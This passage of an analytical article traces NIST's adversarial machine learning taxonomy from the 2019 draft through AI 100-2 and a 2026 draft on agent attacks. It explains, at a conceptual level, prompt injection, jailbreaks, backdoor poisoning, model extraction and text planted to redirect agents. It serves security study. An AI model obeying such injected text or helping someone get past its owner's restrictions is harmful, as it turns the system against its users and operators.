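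The pharmacy camera illustrates their point. Suppose an employee turns logging on, but only authorized staff see the pictures. Confidentiality is intact because nobody has obtained information without permission, but the chain has still recorded customers in violation of its own policy.

AI 100-2 instead makes privacy a top-level category, alongside integrity and availability, and puts model extraction under it. This makes privacy more prominent but creates a new mismatch. Someone who copies a company's model may learn its trade secrets without learning anything about a person, and "confidentiality" describes that loss better.

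### Other commenters

Oprea and Vassilev thank a number of organizations for comments in their March 2023 draft:

- Four US government bodies: the Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI)
- MIT and Georgia Tech
- Google
- The Software Engineering Institute

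The list doesn't show which draft each organization saw, so it doesn't establish who responded to the 2019 version, apart from the SEI, whose comments are public.

### Other classifications of the period

In 2019 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft and colleagues, including researchers at Harvard, published a list of the ways machine-learning systems fail. They divide failures by whether someone caused them deliberately, and describe the deliberate ones by the security property at stake and the access an attacker needs. Spring and colleagues count 11 deliberate kinds. Four of these have no category of their own in the 2019 draft:

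- Backdoors
- Attacks on the supply chain, for example on a model while someone is downloading it
- Recovery of a customer's training data by a malicious machine-learning provider
- Attacks through flaws in the ordinary software that a system depends on

Tabassi and colleagues wrote mainly for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, while the Microsoft list was also for software developers, lawyers, policymakers and security incident responders. Spring and colleagues thought the Microsoft list took better account of deployment than NIST's draft did, though it still gave more attention to classifiers because researchers understood attacks on them best.

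MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration catalogs general flaws that can make software or hardware insecure. In 2020 it had one entry on AML, for systems that fail to detect or handle adversarial changes to their inputs. Spring and colleagues matched this entry to one of Microsoft's 11 failures and suggested that the other ten needed entries too. A catalog like this could have supplied the weaknesses missing from the draft's tree.

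In October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and other organizations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE later developed into ATLAS. The matrix groups attack techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step, from reconnaissance to the final damage. Its format comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of methods hackers use against ordinary computer systems.

The SEI group had already noticed that ATT&CK and the 2019 draft, both written with help from MITRE staff, use the word "technique" in conflicting ways. In ATT&CK, a technique is a way to carry out one step of an intrusion, while in the draft it is a type of attack, such as evasion or poisoning.

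## From the March 2023 draft to the 2025 edition

Oprea and Vassilev published their draft of AI 100-2 on 8 March 2023, the day NIST withdrew the 2019 draft, and accepted comments until 30 September. The finished version, which NIST approved on 2 January 2024, had two more authors, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of the AI security company Robust Intelligence. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute joined them for the 2025 edition, which NIST approved on 20 March. Both institutes are government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI.

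None of the 2019 authors appears on any of the later title pages. Tabassi stayed at NIST and, as its chief AI advisor, discussed the newer report in GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*.

| Version | How it sorts attacks | Consequences or attacker goals | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 draft | Target, technique, knowledge | Integrity, availability and confidentiality violations, as consequences | |
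| March 2023 draft | Learning stage, goal, capability, knowledge | Availability, integrity and privacy, as goals | Backdoors, capabilities |
| 2024 edition | The same, plus type of AI system | Adds abuse | Generative AI, prompt injection |
| 2025 edition | As in 2024 | Misuse replaces abuse | Identifiers, real-world cases, a section on agents |

### Goals and capabilities

The main diagram in the March 2023 draft has a circle for each of three goals: breaking availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. Around each goal are the capabilities an attacker could use to reach it, and each attack is attached to the capabilities it requires. Oprea and Vassilev list six:

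- Training data control: adding or changing training examples
- Model control: changing the model's parameters
- Testing data control: altering the inputs to a finished model
- Label limit: having no control over the labels of training examples
- Source code control: changing the learning algorithm or the software libraries it uses
- Query access: sending inputs to the model and seeing its answers

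Label limit is an odd item because it describes something the attacker cannot do. It covers clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can add pictures to the training data but cannot control how other people label them.

Attacker capabilities are the most useful part of the redesign for a defender. A bank that offers a fraud detector only as an online service knows that outsiders have query access, so it can first address the attacks that require only that. It can address attacks that require model control later, if it trusts the model's supplier.

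The redesigned taxonomy also includes backdoor attacks, which the 2019 draft's taxonomy did not. Oprea and Vassilev call them the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. Someone who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor, for example when a company pays another firm to train its model.

Tabassi and colleagues separated an attack's consequences from the attacker's goals, but AI 100-2 records only goals. The 2025 edition defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to produce predictions that "align with the adversary's objective". An attack that only makes the model less sure of a correct answer, which the 2019 draft calls confidence reduction, fits this definition poorly.

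The 2025 edition replaces the four grades of misclassification with two categories of evasion attack. In targeted attacks, the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, while in untargeted attacks any wrong answer will do. The edition also uses "targeted poisoning" for attacks on a few particular inputs, so it keeps both of the old meanings of "targeted".

The 2025 edition is also still inconsistent about what a white-box attacker knows. Its section on attacker knowledge requires a white-box attacker to know the training data and classifies someone who has the model but not the data as a gray-box attacker. Its section on white-box evasion requires knowledge of only the model's architecture and parameters.

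### Generative AI in the 2024 edition

In the introduction to the March 2023 draft, Oprea and Vassilev treated large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mainly as a privacy risk, because they can repeat personal details from their training data. The 2024 edition added the type of AI system as a fifth dimension and gave generative AI its own taxonomy. The predictive and generative types overlap. For example, a company can use a chatbot for the predictive task of sorting customer reviews into positive and negative.

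The most important new attack was prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in the material as an instruction. The 2025 edition compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that a visitor typed into a form.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text in a web page, email or document that the system will read while working for someone else, so the user is often the victim.

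The 2024 edition also added abuse as a fourth attacker goal, in its chapter on indirect prompt injection. An abuse attack makes a working system serve the attacker's purposes, for instance by getting a search assistant to recommend a fraudulent website.

### What changed in 2025

The 2025 edition replaced abuse with misuse, a different kind of attack in which someone gets around restrictions the system's owner built in, such as training that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. The attacker is often the user, and the people at risk may have no connection with the system. The best-known example is a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats such restrictions.

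What counts as misuse depends on the restrictions the owner chose, so this part of AI 100-2 comes close to the policy-based view of security that the SEI group recommended in 2020. The change of terms is incomplete, though, because the edition's keyword list still includes "abuse" and not "misuse".

The 2025 edition also gives attacks identifiers, so people can refer to them without relying on names. Evasion is NISTAML.022, backdoor poisoning is NISTAML.023 and membership inference is NISTAML.033. The numbering follows no single rule. Prompt injection has the same identifier, NISTAML.018, whatever the attacker's goal, while model poisoning has three: NISTAML.011 for availability, NISTAML.026 for integrity and NISTAML.051 for the supply chain. Anyone counting model-poisoning incidents by identifier would have to add up all three.

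Supply-chain attacks also fit awkwardly into the taxonomy. The 2024 edition already had a section on them, and the 2025 index lists them at the same level as the attacker's goals, even though a supply chain is a way into a system rather than a goal. Someone who tampers with a model before a company downloads it may want to steal data, cause errors or stop the service.

According to its web page for the 2025 edition, NIST posted a new PDF on 1 April 2025 with updated author affiliations and improved alt text for the figures. On 3 June 2025, NIST reported an error on page x, where the index of attacks begins, and it plans to correct it in a future revision.

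The real-world cases are among the most informative additions. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in order to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Some people wore masks, and others used deepfakes or photographs of other people. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

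In another case, researchers studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. They examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, about 2%. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using gradient-based methods. This supports Spring and colleagues' complaint that research concentrates too much on tiny changes. The malware cases in the same section are weaker evidence about real attackers, because researchers carried out those attacks as demonstrations.

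The 2025 edition covers agents only briefly. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reading each result before taking the next step. Text planted on a page the agent visits can redirect its later actions. The edition explains this in its account of generative AI, but its separate section on agent security is less than a page long.

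### The stop-sign attack reclassified

The stop-sign attack, in which the attacker uses a substitute model to prepare an altered sign, looks different in AI 100-2. The 2025 categories apply as follows:

| Dimension | Querying the classifier | Showing it the altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Predictive AI | Predictive AI |
| Stage | Deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Privacy compromise | Integrity violation |
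| Capability | Query access | Query access and testing data control |
| Knowledge | Black box | Black box |
| Attack | Model extraction (NISTAML.031) | Black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) |
| Mitigations | Limiting queries, detecting suspicious ones | Adversarial training, randomized smoothing, formal verification |

The querying had no clear place in the 2019 tree but now falls under model extraction. In that category, the 2025 edition discusses "functionally equivalent" copies, which differ from the original model but perform about as well. However, it also describes training a substitute as a method of black-box evasion, so an analyst could reasonably file the whole attack under that category (NISTAML.025).

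The 2025 edition notes that it uses "privacy" where traditional security taxonomies more often use "confidentiality", because AML researchers tend to use "privacy" for attacks on both models and data.

Two older problems remain. The 2019 tree separated physical attacks from digital ones, but the 2025 edition discusses stickers on road signs under white-box evasion, a category that does not fit an attacker who can only send queries. The edition also uses three terms for the attacker's copy within two pages (substitute, surrogate and shadow model), although the 2019 glossary was partly meant to sort out such synonyms.

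According to the 2025 edition, exact extraction of a model is impossible, and even building a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But some models are easier to copy than the worst case, and researchers have calculated the weights of some networks algebraically. An attacker also doesn't need an equivalent copy to fool the classifier, because a substitute that makes similar mistakes is enough. They could even skip the substitute and search for a working change to the input with queries alone, which typically takes recent methods fewer than 1,000 queries.

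### Mitigations and their limits

The 2019 taxonomy sorted defenses by phase. AI 100-2 discusses mitigations alongside the attacks they address and covers their failures much more openly. The 2025 edition reports that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that another group defeated 13 defenses by designing an attack for each. It recommends testing any new defense against attacks designed specifically for it, since a defense that stops well-known attacks may fail against someone who knows how it works.

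Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a result, shows why it helps to match mitigations to attacks. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, M is the procedure and S is any set of possible results, then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε gives strong protection. With ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with the record as without it, which directly limits membership inference. Differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. Researchers have also reported that it works poorly against property inference, in which the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain disease.

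In practice, organizations often choose a large ε to keep their results accurate. The 2025 edition gives the example of the 2020 US Census release, which used ε = 19.61. That allows a factor of about 330 million, so the formula alone guarantees very little. The real leakage may be far smaller, because the formula covers the worst case. The edition therefore recommends privacy audits, in which testers often add artificial, easily recognized records to the training data and check whether the model reveals them.

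Most other mitigations offer no guarantee that can be calculated. Oprea and Vassilev contrasted machine learning with cryptography, which they described as resting on information-theoretic proofs. Most everyday encryption actually relies on the assumption that certain problems are hard to compute, but they were right that the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs. People therefore adopt mitigations because they seem to work.

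The later editions are more pessimistic about mitigations. The 2024 edition added a section on theoretical limits, and the 2025 edition notes that researchers have begun to publish impossibility results, which prove limits on how effective common mitigations can be. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported NIST's warning that no foolproof protection exists.

In June 2026 NIST added its own proof, which extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In its announcement, NIST presents its proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

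### What AI 100-2 leaves out

Like the 2019 draft, AI 100-2 excludes unintentional failures, but NIST deals with some of these elsewhere. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people, which covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks.

AI 100-2 also leaves out ordinary attacks on the platform that hosts a model. It counts reconstructing a model through queries as model extraction, but not breaking into the server and copying the file, even though the owner loses the same thing. The boundary is not entirely consistent, because the 2025 edition includes under model extraction attacks that measure a chip's electromagnetic emissions or exploit a weakness in computer memory.

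AI 100-2 also gives little help with setting priorities. It does not recommend how much risk to accept, and the first two versions state that estimating likelihoods is beyond their scope.

The editions do not claim to be complete, and the literature is growing too fast for them to be. Oprea and Vassilev found more than 5,000 papers on AML from 2021 and 2022 in one large online archive. By July 2024, the total since 2021 had passed 11,000.

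### Use, criticism and the November 2026 draft

NIST refers to the taxonomy in its own work on AI security. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure AI agents, and its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cited the 2025 edition as a resource on AML in general. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive replies. NIST's slides for a January 2026 workshop also list the edition among related publications. The workshop was about NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft that applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI.

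The OECD's AI Policy Navigator, an international database of AI policies, added the 2025 edition in May 2026. A national contact point submitted the entry, so the listing is not evidence that other governments have adopted the edition's terms.

Cisco has both promoted the taxonomy and pointed out its limits. Introducing the 2025 edition, Cisco wrote that the partnership behind it aimed to meet the need for a "comprehensive adversarial AI threat landscape". In December 2025 the company published its own framework, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, which describes existing guidance as fragmented and notes that AI 100-2 is not meant to be exhaustive. The criticism is fair but hardly independent, since two of the edition's authors worked for Cisco, which now offers a competing framework.

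NIST has since turned to the gap on agents with a new draft, SP 2400-102 E2026, by Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin, published on 9 November 2026. In its bulletin, NIST describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents, with a separate index for them. On its publication page, NIST now calls the AI 100-2 series "historical" and gives 18 December 2026 as the deadline for comments. The 2025 edition remains the latest finished version.

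The new draft also replaces the earlier editions' "AI systems" with "SI systems", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use "SI", for superintelligence, instead of "AI". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, existing legal definitions stay the same for now. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI" in December. The draft's abstract still describes its terminology as consistent with the AML literature, but that literature calls these systems AI, and many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds.
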